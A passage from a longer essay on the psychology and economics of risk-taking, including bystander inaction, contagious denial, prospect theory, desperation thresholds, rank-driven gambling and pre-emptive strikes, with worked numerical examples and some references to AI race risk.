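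In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published a well-known experiment on how people in groups respond to danger. Participants filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 75% of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one of the ten who sat with two of the experimenters' assistants did so. The assistants had ignored the smoke. *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008) quotes the researchers' description of the other nine, who coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window but kept working for the full six minutes. Other participants sat in groups of three with no assistants, and a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, says that someone reported the smoke in only three of these eight groups. If each person had been as likely to report it as someone alone, about 98%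 of the groups would have had at least one person report it.

Groups can also fail to act because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will deal with the problem. In another experiment described in the Macmillan textbook, participants heard someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Participants could not see the other listeners, so nobody's calm could have reassured them. People who leave a problem to others may still judge the danger correctly. Diffusion of responsibility may also have contributed to the silence in the smoky room. To separate its effect from that of misjudgement, an experimenter would have to ask participants privately how dangerous they thought the smoke was.

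Latané and Darley began their work after the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 without intervening. UChicago Medicine's *UChicago study shows "Bystander Effect" not exclusive to humans* describes that story as inaccurate. A 1981 review of more than 50 studies still supported the general finding that people are less likely to help when others are present, according to *Bystander Effect* (2019). But researchers who watched security-camera recordings of real street conflicts in three places found that at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time. The podcast Skeptoid reports that intervention was most likely when the most bystanders were present.

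These results are partly consistent, because a victim can be more likely to get help from a group even when each member is less likely to act. If a lone witness has a 50% chance of helping and each of ten witnesses has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten helps is 89%. This cannot explain the smoke experiment, where a group of three was less likely to raise the alarm than one person. A better explanation is that a street fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent might be harmless. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* summarises a meta-analysis in which the presence of others discouraged people less when the situation seemed dangerous.

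Clear emergencies do not remove the effect entirely. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to call for help or fetch a defibrillator when others were around, and to help when they thought someone more competent was there. The study measured what people said they would do. Pluralistic ignorance is therefore most plausible when a danger is still ambiguous, especially if people assume that the experts would have spoken up. Officials who assess a risk over several months also have time to ask each other what they think, whereas the participants in the waiting room had six minutes and mostly did not ask.

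### Beliefs that cost their holders nothing

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that people indulge in appealing beliefs when being wrong does them almost no harm, which he calls "rational irrationality". If a voter would gain $10,000 from the better of two policies but has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, knowing which policy is better is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If the worse policy suits her self-image, she loses almost nothing by believing in it. By contrast, a farmer who chooses his planting date based on what he would like to believe may lose his crop.

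The same reasoning applies to the danger from advanced AI. Most people can't change whether a catastrophe happens, so an accurate opinion about it makes them no safer. Their opinion may depend more on whether worrying would make them look clever or unhinged to their friends. Someone with shares in an AI company has a small financial reason to dismiss the danger, which is enough if being accurate brings no benefit.

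If this argument is right, people's opinions will be inaccurate, but not necessarily complacent. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a forum post, cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which concern about AI exceeded excitement by three to one. The public has evidently not ignored the subject, although people risk nothing by telling a pollster they are worried. A better test is whether people become more accurate when they have more to lose from errors. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, higher payments often failed to make people more accurate.

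This argument does not apply to people who can affect the outcome. Suppose a head of government can change the risk of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and counts the catastrophe as a loss of 900. An accurate belief could then be worth 18 to her, but only 0.0000018 to a citizen with a one-in-ten-million chance of influencing her decision. The leader has a strong reason to find out the truth, so a lack of incentive can't explain her mistake if she misjudges the danger. She may also know the risk and accept it, as Ines did. And if she needs votes, millions of citizens with little reason to check their beliefs can make precautions unpopular, even though no single citizen's belief matters.

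The argument also assumes that people care only about themselves. An employee whose work raised the risk of human extinction by 0.001% might reasonably ignore the added danger to himself. But among 8 billion people, that increase amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, which is hard to ignore for anyone who cares about strangers.

### Denial that spreads

People with a lot at stake may still avoid the truth if it is painful. *Counteracting deliberate ignorance of academic bullying and harassment* describes bystanders who choose not to seek information because it could bring distress or guilt. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when such avoidance spreads through a group.

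In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. After bad news, each member can face it and stop investing, or deny it and keep investing. Denial lets a member enjoy feeling hopeful until the results arrive, but it also leads him to make a bad investment.

When a group gets bad news and carrying on would harm it, members who deny the news make everyone's prospects worse. This makes the truth more painful, which gives each of the others more reason to deny it too. If carrying on would still benefit the others, as when a losing team keeps playing hard, members who deny the news improve the others' prospects and make the truth easier to face. Some members may still deny it for their own comfort, but denial does not spread from one member to another.

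Let *H* be the value of investing after good news, *L* its value after bad news, and *q* the probability of good news. A share *α* of each member's payoff depends on his own choice and the rest depends on the choices of others. Denial is contagious if *L* is negative. The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, provided its members' desire for hope is neither too weak nor too strong, if

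(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *α*)(−*L*).

The right side is the harm each member suffers from the others' denial. The left side is the hope a habitual denier loses because he can't fully trust good news, since he knows he would have explained away bad news.

For example, suppose that good news has a 90% probability, *H* is 10, *L* is −10 and *α* is one half. The left side is 2 and the right side is 5, so the condition holds. Suppose also that investing costs 1, denial itself takes no effort, and members care half as much about looking forward to a result as about the result itself. After bad news, a member's payoffs are:

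| | Others face the news | Others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| **Member faces the news** | 0 | −7.5 |
| **Member denies it** | −1 | −7 |

When the others accept the bad news, a denier pays 1 and loses 5 on his own investment, but his hope of earning 10 is worth 5, so his total is −1. When the others deny the news, a realist loses 5 through their investments and another 2.5 in dread, for a total of −7.5. A denier pays 1 and loses 10, but his hope is worth 4, for a total of −7. His hope is worth less than in the first case because he thinks there is a 10% chance that he has explained away bad news.

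Each member does best by doing what the others do, as in the stag hunt, but shared denial gives everyone a payoff 7 lower than shared realism does. If only a tenth of a member's payoff depended on the others, the right side would fall to 1, and shared denial and shared realism would no longer both be possible outcomes.

A larger loss can end the denial. If *L* were −15, a member whose peers all denied the news would get −11.25 by facing it and −12.25 by denying it. But Bénabou shows that worse news can also push a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are closely tied. So we cannot tell from the model whether people are more likely to deny a catastrophe than a smaller disaster.

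In a hierarchy, denial tends to spread downwards, because a manager's mistakes usually hurt workers more than workers' mistakes hurt the manager. Once a group is in denial, its members may refuse to listen to anyone who repeats the bad news, so Bénabou recommends protecting whistle-blowers and free speech in advance. Revealing everyone's private doubts could end pluralistic ignorance, but it may not help with this kind of denial, since every member has already seen the warning.

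Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such denial in a whole firm or market. He relied partly on case studies and official inquiries into failures, including the losses of two space shuttles and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Investigators chose these cases because they ended badly, which makes hindsight a problem. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension savings in the company's shares, and most never moved the money, though they could have at almost any time. They may have been in denial or unaware that anything was wrong.

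### Did mortgage bankers know?

The American housing bubble allows a better test. House prices in 20 metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks helped drive the rise by securitising mortgages (bundling them into securities and selling them to investors). The official inquiry into the crisis later wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". If bankers knew prices would fall, they were gambling with other people's money.

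*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public records to examine when 400 mid-level securitisation managers had bought and sold their own homes. The managers, who included vice presidents and managing directors, came from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. The paper compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. A manager who expected a crash would have sold a spare home, or at least avoided buying another.

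| Per 100 homeowners | Managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Same, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers were no more cautious than the others. The evidence that they were unusually bold is weaker, because after adjusting for age and for owning several homes, their purchases clearly exceeded the analysts' only in 2005. Compared with keeping the homes they had owned at the start, buying and selling between 2000 and 2010 cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse on this measure than those who bought them, although sellers are most often suspected of knowing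 about the danger.

Cheng and colleagues checked several other explanations. The managers reported higher incomes than before but did not spend a smaller multiple of income on their homes, as people who expected their bonuses to end might have done. They borrowed about the same share of the price as the analysts, typically 80%. They also did not favor states where lenders have more trouble recovering a borrower's other assets.

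This is evidence that managers were mistaken rather than knowingly reckless, because a manager who was deceiving investors had no reason to deceive himself when he bought a house. But the study tested only whether managers thought a crash was likely and imminent, and one who gave it a 20% chance might still have bought a home he wanted. The study also had no data on whether managers had protected themselves with other investments, or what they thought about subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. The averages may also hide a few managers who did know.

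A mistaken belief is misjudgement only if the evidence supported a better one, and Cheng and colleagues accept that the bubble may have been impossible to identify at the time. Some evidence suggests that people could have done better. A preliminary version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) found that lawyers who did specialise in property made better home transactions than the managers. Bénabou also cites research by Foote and colleagues (2012) on banks that kept many of their own mortgage securities. The banks' analysts understood fairly well how much the securities would lose if house prices fell, but gave such a fall a very low probability, even after prices had begun to drop nationwide.

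The managers lost their own money when they misjudged the market, so their purchases are poorly explained by the idea that people hold false beliefs when being wrong costs them nothing. Pluralistic ignorance is possible, because each manager worked among experts who seemed untroubled, but researchers can't tell from home sales whether the managers had private doubts. Bénabou considers the study consistent with contagious denial, in which the people with the most to lose from bad news are the most reluctant to accept it. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms that did best. But optimists may have chosen to work in mortgages, or optimistic staff may have caused their firms' losses. To show that denial spread, researchers would need the managers' private forecasts from before the crash, and evidence that those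 forecasts changed with their colleagues' forecasts.

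## Desperation: avoiding loss, meeting a need and catching up

Ines accepted a known risk of catastrophe because her alternative was poor. Most people would call her desperate, which could mean that she wants to avoid a loss, get enough money for her basic needs, or overtake a rival. The director of a failing company may want all three at once, but the motives are worth separating because they lead people to take risks in different circumstances, and an offer that stops one person from gambling may not stop another.

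### Avoiding a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. They judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually their current situation, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. In a commonly used version of the theory, a gain of *x* has a value of *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has a value of −2.25 × *x*^0.88. The exponent makes each further unit gained or lost matter slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

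Suppose someone must either lose 50 for certain or take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. Both options lose 50 on average. By the formula, the sure loss is worth about −70 and the even chance of losing 100 is worth about −65 (half of −129), so the person gambles. If the same amounts are gains, a sure 50 is worth 31 and an even chance of 100 is worth 29, so the person takes the sure gain. This switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses is called the reflection effect.

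Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble mainly when a loss is already certain or likely. When a loss is unlikely, people who read the odds tend to overweight it, which psychologists call probability weighting. Suppose Nadia can pay 5 for insurance or accept a 5% chance of losing 100. Without probability weighting, the payment is worth −9.3 to her and the gamble −6.5, so she goes uninsured. If she treats the 5% chance as if it were 8%, the gamble is worth −10.4 and she buys the insurance. Similarly, someone who is comfortable and reads about a small chance of ruin is likely to be cautious.

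Choices also depend heavily on the reference point. Suppose a company lost 50 last year, and its owner can either do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of recovering the 50 and losing another 50. If he compares outcomes with last year's position, doing nothing is worth −70 to him and the gamble −65, so he gambles. If he has accepted the loss and counts from today, doing nothing is worth 0 and the gamble about −20, so he refuses. Some political scientists explain Japan's decision for war in 1941 by arguing that its leaders compared outcomes with an earlier position rather than their current one. Such explanations are hard to test, because a researcher who already knows that someone gambled can usually find a reference point from which that person was facing a loss.

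Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on choices by students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, with 64 to 141 people answering each question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. Sixteen of these questions had produced a clear preference in 1979, and 15 of them produced the same clear preference again. But the preferences were usually weaker, with 77% of the effects in individual countries smaller than the originals.

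The reflection effect, which matters most for desperation, replicated least well. The other five effects that Ruggeri and colleagues tested appeared in all 19 countries, while 73% of the tests of the reflection effect succeeded. One pair of questions showed it in only 16% of countries. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that this result does not count against the effect, because participants were almost evenly divided on both questions and so there was no preference to reverse. They also discuss an earlier replication in which no participant showed all nine of the patterns tested. People often gamble to avoid a loss, but the theory is a poor guide to what a particular leader will do.

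### Meeting a need

In *The desperation threshold*, du Buisson de Courson (2026) points out that findings on poverty and risk taking seem to contradict each other. In a sample of 17,000 Swedes, poorer people were less likely to put their savings into risky assets such as shares, even after researchers allowed for how much they invested. But in American states with lotteries, the average adult in the poorest 1% of postcodes spends about $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%. He and two colleagues offer an explanation of both findings in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2026).

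Their desperation threshold model starts from the fact that some needs are all-or-nothing. A tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still lose her home. A small loss therefore does great harm to someone who can only just cover basic needs. Once someone has fallen below that threshold, a further loss does little harm because the needs already go unmet, but a gain large enough to reach the threshold is worth a great deal.

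Suppose the threshold is 100 and people can either take a sure gain of 5 or accept a gamble with a 20% chance of gaining 20 and an 80% chance of losing 10. On average, the gamble loses 4. The table shows each person's chance of ending up with at least 100.

| Starts with | After the sure gain | After the gamble | Chance of meeting needs with the sure gain | Chance of meeting needs with the gamble |
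|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 80 | 95 or 65 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 95 | 110 or 80 | 0% | 20% |
| 98 | 103 | 118 or 88 | 100% | 20% |
| 105 | 110 | 125 or 95 | 100% | 20% |
| 150 | 155 | 170 or 140 | 100% | 100% |

The person with 90 can reach the threshold only by gambling, and the person with 105 can be sure of staying above it only by refusing the gamble. Being poor doesn't by itself make the gamble attractive, since the person with 98 can reach the threshold safely and the person with 75 can't reach it either way. The person with 150 will stay above the threshold whatever happens, so she takes the sure gain, which is worth more on average.

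Prospect theory would not separate these people if each counted from what they have now, because they all face the same gains and losses. In the threshold model, people care about where an outcome leaves them and not about whether it is a gain or a loss. They also make no error. They maximise expected utility, but the utility function has an unusual shape. In the thesis, it is

*U*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) + *x*/50,

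where *x* is the distance from the threshold and the second term applies only above it. Consider an even chance of gaining or losing 2 units. For someone 2 units below the threshold, doing nothing is worth 0.12 and gambling is worth 0.26. For someone 2 units above it, doing nothing is worth 0.92 and gambling 0.78. For someone 20 units above it, both are worth 1.40.

In laboratory tests, people behave much as the model predicts. In one experiment, 115 Canadian students gathered apples in a computer game and earned $2 if they collected enough to "survive the week". The trees had the same average yield, but some varied more than others. The less likely students were to reach the target with the steady tree, the more often they chose the variable one. In another set of experiments, participants were more likely to steal points from other players when they had fewer than they needed for a cash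 bonus. Du Buisson de Courson lists nine such studies, and nearly all the results agree, although five of the studies had 15 participants or fewer. The experimenters also told participants exactly where the threshold was, information that people don't get in ordinary life.

Mishra and colleagues (2012) compared need with loss directly. They varied whether a safe choice could meet participants' requirement and, separately, whether the options were presented as gains or losses. Both affected how often people took the risky option, but need had a considerably larger effect.

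Evidence from outside the laboratory is more realistic but harder to interpret. In twentieth-century Bangladesh, farmers could grow rice to eat or jute to sell. Jute often earned more, but it made a family's food supply two to three times as variable. Farmers with large holdings planted proportionally more jute than those with medium-sized ones, which makes sense if they had more to fall back on, but the farmers with the smallest holdings also planted a lot. After an unexpected flood in Australia, homeowners with large losses took more risks in a gambling task than neighbours whose houses were just above the waterline. This comparison is close to a natural experiment, but prospect theory could explain the result equally well, since the flooded owners had suffered a loss as well as a shortage. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges that his informal search probably favoured findings that fit the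 model.

### A survey of 472 adults in France and the UK

*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025), by the same three researchers, tests the model on people who were unlikely to starve. A panel of 232 French and 240 British adults answered a questionnaire once a month for a year. Each time, they made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure sum, which rose from €100 to €700. On average, they chose the gamble 2.3 times out of seven.

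The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure was household income relative to unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The subjective measure combined participants' estimates of their risk of destitution, of losing a suitable home and of losing a suitable job. The table compares the poorest 5% of answers on each measure with all answers. Extreme risk takers chose the gamble at least five times, so they turned down a sure sum worth more than the gamble's average. Extreme risk avoiders never chose it, even when the sure sum was only €100.

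| Answers | Extreme risk takers | Extreme risk avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Poorest 5%, objective measure | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Poorest 5%, subjective measure | 12.0% | 23.7% |

Both extremes were more common among the poorest, although the rise from 6.0% to 8.4% could be due to chance. Even in these groups, extreme risk-avoiders far outnumbered extreme risk-takers. People who found it harder to manage financially took fewer risks on average, so a study of averages alone would have found only greater caution.

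The evidence for a V-shape, in which risk taking first falls and then rises as people get poorer, was mixed. The researchers found it with the subjective measure when they fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point. Only 3.9% of answers lay below this point, but the relationship was 19 times as steep there as above it. With the objective measure, about 1% of answers lay below the turning point, and the rise in risk taking among the very poorest was not statistically significant. Smooth curves did not fit significantly better than a straight line on either measure.

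The researchers suggest that people's own judgments of their situation are more accurate than an income figure, because people know about their savings and prospects. But anxiety could make a person more pessimistic about money and more willing to gamble. A separate prediction, that risk taking would vary more among poorer people, had much stronger support. It is also easier to satisfy, because more than one process could produce that pattern. For example, people who take reckless risks may become poor as a result, and so may people who turn down good opportunities.

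This survey helps separate misjudgement from risk acceptance because participants knew that the chance of winning was 50%. Those who preferred the gamble to a sure €500 were therefore willing to accept risk. People might choose differently with real money. Du Buisson de Courson cites an experiment by Holt and Laury (2002) in which hypothetical and real choices followed a similar pattern, but people became more cautious about real gambles as the stakes rose.

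Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, in *Living on the Edge* (2026), surveyed 300 British participants and interviewed 14 people with very low incomes in France about how they had coped. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating, stealing and other risky acts were rare, and occurred only when people were in severe hardship and had no outside support. Participants often turned to relatives, friends or public services, so their own income was a poor measure of what they could draw on.

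Du Buisson de Courson admits that he entirely missed the importance of social support when he built the model. He calls it a "toy model" and worries that he and his colleagues have begun to treat the threshold as something real. The interviews suggest a narrower claim, that need leads people to gamble only after they have run out of safer ways to meet it.

### Failing banks and other people's losses

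The law can also create a threshold by limiting what someone can lose. The owners of a bank with limited liability lose their shares if it fails, but they do not have to repay its depositors themselves. Once the bank's debts exceed its assets, the owners have nothing left to lose and may gamble for recovery by taking large risks in the hope of making the bank solvent again.

Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and owes 100. A safe investment would increase the assets to 95. A risky one has a 20% chance of increasing them to 130 and an 80% chance of reducing them to 60.

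| | Average value of assets | Average payoff to owners | Average shortfall for creditors or the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe investment | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Risky investment | 74 | 6 | 32 |

The owners do better with the risky investment, although it destroys 21 in value compared with the safe one. They may be rich, with no unmet needs. They resemble the version of Ines who collects the whole gain from her project but bears only a tenth of the loss. The same owners could have been careful a year earlier, when the bank was healthy. With assets of 150, say, they would have borne the first 50 of any loss themselves.

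This incentive does not apply equally to everyone in the bank. A manager who expects to find another job has a reason to stop gambling, since they have a reputation to protect. One who is hiding losses may face prosecution if they come to light, and so has a reason to gamble harder than the owners would. An outsider who knows only that the bank is insolvent therefore cannot tell what its staff will do.

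### Catching up with a rival

In a contest, people may gamble even if they have enough to live on and no losses to recover. Need and rank can overlap, because what people consider necessary depends partly on what others have. According to Du Buisson de Courson, the income people think they need rises about half as fast as their own income. In *Reply to van Hoorn*, Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Hannay (2017) defend their evidence that perceived need helps explain why inequality is associated with greater risk taking. Van Hoorn accepts this evidence but thinks inequality also affects risk taking in another way. A prize for the winner gives even the very rich a separate reason to take risks.

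Suppose Vera expects to finish 10 points behind Omar, and the gap between their results is normally distributed. If its standard deviation is 5, she overtakes him about 2% of the time. If she chooses a riskier strategy that raises the standard deviation to 20, she overtakes him 31% of the time, although her average result is no better. Omar would prefer less variation, because taking the same risk himself would cut his chance of winning from 98% to 69%. If Vera were 60 points behind, the riskier strategy would give her only about a 0.1% chance of winning, so she would have little reason to choose it.

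Now suppose that the riskier strategy also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that harms them both. Winning is worth 100 and losing without a disaster is worth 0. The riskier strategy raises Vera's chance of winning without a disaster from 2.3% to 27.8%, so she takes the risk unless the disaster is worth less than about −255 to her. Omar would not take it even if the disaster were no worse for him than losing, since it makes him less likely to win. They can agree about the danger and still act differently because Vera is behind and Omar is ahead.

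Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, tested whether people who are behind take more risks. They studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their best successful attempt in each counts towards the final score. Before each attempt, they announce the weight they will try. A heavier weight brings a better score if they lift it but makes failure more likely, so the announced weight shows how much risk they intended to take, regardless of whether the lift succeeded.

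The same athletes took more risk when they were behind, but this effect peaked at sixth place. Announced weights rose from first place to sixth, then fell, and from about 17th place onwards were no different from the leader's. After allowing for the effect of earlier lifts on an athlete's rank, Genakos and Pagliero found that athletes in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates gave a difference of about 0.7 to 0.9 kg.

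The largest differences between neighbouring places were between first and second and between third and fourth, as one would expect if athletes were responding to prizes. An athlete in third place has a medal to protect, while one in fourth can only gain one. The fall after sixth place fits the example of Vera when she is 60 points behind. A study that compared only the leader with the last athlete would have found no difference.

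Evidence from other contests is less clear. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies of mutual funds, by Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in which funds with poor results by midyear had more volatile returns in the second half. Fund managers compete for new investors on relative performance, so those who are behind have a reason to gamble. But the researchers had to infer risk taking from returns. Even if a manager changes nothing, a fund's returns can become more volatile because the shares it already holds do. The weightlifting study avoids this problem because athletes state in advance what weight they will try to lift.

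Grund and Gürtler (2005) found that losing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. But *Leading effect vs risk taking in dynamic tournaments*, a study of professional two-game contests, found that teams took almost no extra risk when behind. It compared teams that had an advantage in the first game with teams that had it in the second, an order that did not depend on ability. So being behind does not always lead to noticeably more risk taking, even when the prize is large.

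How much risk people take also depends on where they think they stand. In the theoretical model of *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), a player who slightly overrates her advantage takes more risk than a realistic player would, while one who believes she has a large advantage takes less. Overconfidence could therefore make a contest safer if it led both sides to believe they were comfortably ahead, but more dangerous if it led both to believe one bold move would settle it.

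### When threat makes organisations rigid

In 1981 the organisation researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that a threat has the opposite effect and tends to make people and organisations rigid. Decision-makers consider less information, control moves to the top, and the organisation falls back on what it already knows how to do. If this is right, a company in trouble is more likely to cut costs and repeat its old strategy than to stake everything on a new one.

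Rigid behavior can also be a gamble. If a newspaper loses readers every year and its owner keeps printing the same product, the business may be more likely to fail than if he tried something new. Similarly, a laboratory under pressure in a race may keep its old schedule and ignore a new warning, which increases the danger. To test whether rigidity or gambling is the stronger effect, researchers need to compare the range of likely outcomes under each course of action, because an unfamiliar choice is not necessarily a risky one.

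James March and Zur Shapira, who studied how managers think about risk, suggested that both responses are possible because a manager's attention shifts between meeting a target and the organisation's survival. Managers who focus on a missed target look for ways to reach it, including risky ones, while those who focus on survival avoid anything that might end the organisation.

Suppose a company has 30 in cash and a target of 100, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. A new product has an even chance of earning 80 or losing 40. Launching it gives the company a 50% chance of reaching 110, when it would otherwise miss its target, and a 50% chance of bankruptcy, which it can avoid by doing nothing. The product looks attractive if the director thinks about the target and terrible if she thinks about survival, even though her information and probability estimates are the same in both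 cases.

This account helps explain why companies in similar trouble behave differently, but researchers can't easily use it for prediction unless they know what the decision-makers were paying attention to. They could look for this in board minutes or vary it in an experiment. A board may think about survival just after hearing from its bank manager, and about the target after a presentation on a competitor's sales. In the threshold model, by contrast, the director's choice would depend on which outcome, bankruptcy or missing the target, left her basic needs unmet, regardless of which she had heard about last.

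### A tolerable way out

A better alternative should stop desperate people from gambling, as it would have stopped Ines. How good the alternative has to be depends on what they are trying to achieve.

A small concession may be enough to stop someone from gambling to avoid a loss. In the prospect theory example, a person preferred an even chance of losing 100 to a sure loss of 50. The same formula implies that she would accept a sure loss of 45 instead of the gamble. She might also stop gambling without any concession if she came to see the loss as past and measured gains and losses from her current position.

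Someone may turn down a concession that falls just short of what they need. The person with 90 gambled rather than take a safe gain of 5. He would also gamble if the safe gain were 9, but not if it were 10, because then he would be certain to reach the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, raising the possible loss from 10 to 40 would not deter him, since he would be below the threshold anyway.

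In a contest, a prize for second place can serve the same purpose. Suppose a disaster is worth −100 to Vera. She would take the riskier strategy if losing safely were worth nothing, but the safer one if it were worth more than about 44. She would still prefer to win, but she would have something to lose by causing a disaster. Tan's proposal to give the follower in a race part of the prize works similarly.

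The closest real-world evidence concerns crime, which Du Buisson de Courson treats as a risky way to get money. Rudolph and Starke (2020) reviewed 41 cross-national studies, 32 of which found that more generous welfare was associated with less crime. A guaranteed basic income trial in Manitoba reduced both property and violent crime. Studies of punishment have found that a higher chance of being caught deters people, while harsher sentences have little effect. These findings fit the threshold model. However, countries with generous welfare also differ from others in many ways, and harsher sentences may fail to deter for other reasons, such as offenders not knowing what the sentences are.

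Better safety nets reduce desperate gambles but may increase ordinary risk-taking. In a comparison of six countries, people with more extensive welfare provision chose more risky options in hypothetical gambles. Elsewhere, generous provision has been associated with more people starting businesses. The threshold model accounts for this too, because people just above the threshold can take a sensible risk once they know that failure will not leave them destitute.

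A rescue can also make matters worse if it limits losses without giving people anything to protect. Limited liability has this effect on the owners of the insolvent bank. Suppose an insurer that cannot close the bank by force offers the owners 7 to give it up. They accept, because the gamble is worth only 6 to them. The insurer pays 17, including the existing shortfall of 10, but avoids an expected cost of 32. However, owners of other banks may learn to expect a payment if they get into trouble, and take more risks while their banks are still healthy, which may leave more of them desperate later.

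Desperate people also have to believe the offer. Suppose someone promises the person with 90 a gain of 10 if he does not gamble, and he will be left with 90 if the promise is broken. His gamble has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold, so he should accept the promise only if he thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being kept. A desperate person may therefore accept a fairly doubtful promise if his gamble is unlikely to succeed. If the gamble had an 80% chance of success, he would need to be more than 80% sure of the promise, and a rival he distrusts could hardly persuade him of that.

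## Fear of a rival and the urge to act first

A person who distrusts a rival is often afraid of it too, and fear usually makes people more cautious. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people estimated risks optimistically and preferred risky options. This held whether the emotion arose naturally or was induced. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, possibly because anger tends to make people feel certain and in control, while fear does the opposite.

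*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 participants. The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caution meant either avoiding a risky choice or judging a risk to be greater. Among studies of choices, the correlation was 0.31 when participants could win real rewards and 0.14 when they could not. But individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and studies that produced more intense fear did not find more caution.

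Wake and colleagues examined only fear unrelated to the decision, such as the after-effects of a frightening film. But a leader who fears a rival fears something that the decision itself may prevent or provoke. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012), one of the few studies to link fear with more risk taking, compared bets on chance with bets on another person. Wake and colleagues point out that when another person was involved, the financially safe choice was to stop cooperating and risk the social consequences. So the cautious choice in a contest may also be hostile.

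### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a homeowner and a burglar who meet, both carrying guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so to avoid being shot. Abbink, Dong and Huang explain in *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019) that each also realises the other is thinking the same way, which gives both another reason to shoot. This is pre-emption, which means acting first because one expects the rival to act, rather than because one wants the conflict.

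Suppose two states, A and B, have missiles aimed at each other. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **A strikes** | −20, −100 | −60, −60 |

Both states prefer peace to every other outcome. As in the stag hunt, each does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same. If A believes B will strike with probability *p*, it expects −100*p* from holding back and −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −20 − 40*p*, from striking. Striking is better for A when *p* exceeds one third.

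When *p* is exactly one third, both options have an expected value of about −33, but holding back is riskier because it leads to either 0 or −100, while striking leads to either −20 or −60. A state that dislikes uncertainty, or thinks mainly about the worst case, will strike even when *p* is somewhat below one third. This helps resolve the puzzle about fear. If fear makes A think an attack is more likely and also makes A keener to avoid the largest loss, both effects push it towards striking first.

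### How knowing about the other's fear makes things worse

In general, a state strikes when *p* exceeds

*c* / (*c* + *h* − *m*),

where *c* is what it loses by striking a rival that holds back, *h* is what it loses if the rival strikes while it holds back, and *m* is what it loses in a mutual attack. For the states in the table, this limit is 20/60, or one third.

Suppose each state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is an aggressor who will strike whatever happens. An ordinary state, with the payoffs in the table, would tolerate this risk. But some states are more vulnerable, perhaps because they keep all their missiles at a few bases, and would lose 400 if a rival struck first. A vulnerable state tolerates a risk of only about 5.6%, so it strikes, although it would much rather have peace. If an ordinary state also thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is vulnerable, it expects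 a strike with 35% probability, which is more than it tolerates, so it strikes too.

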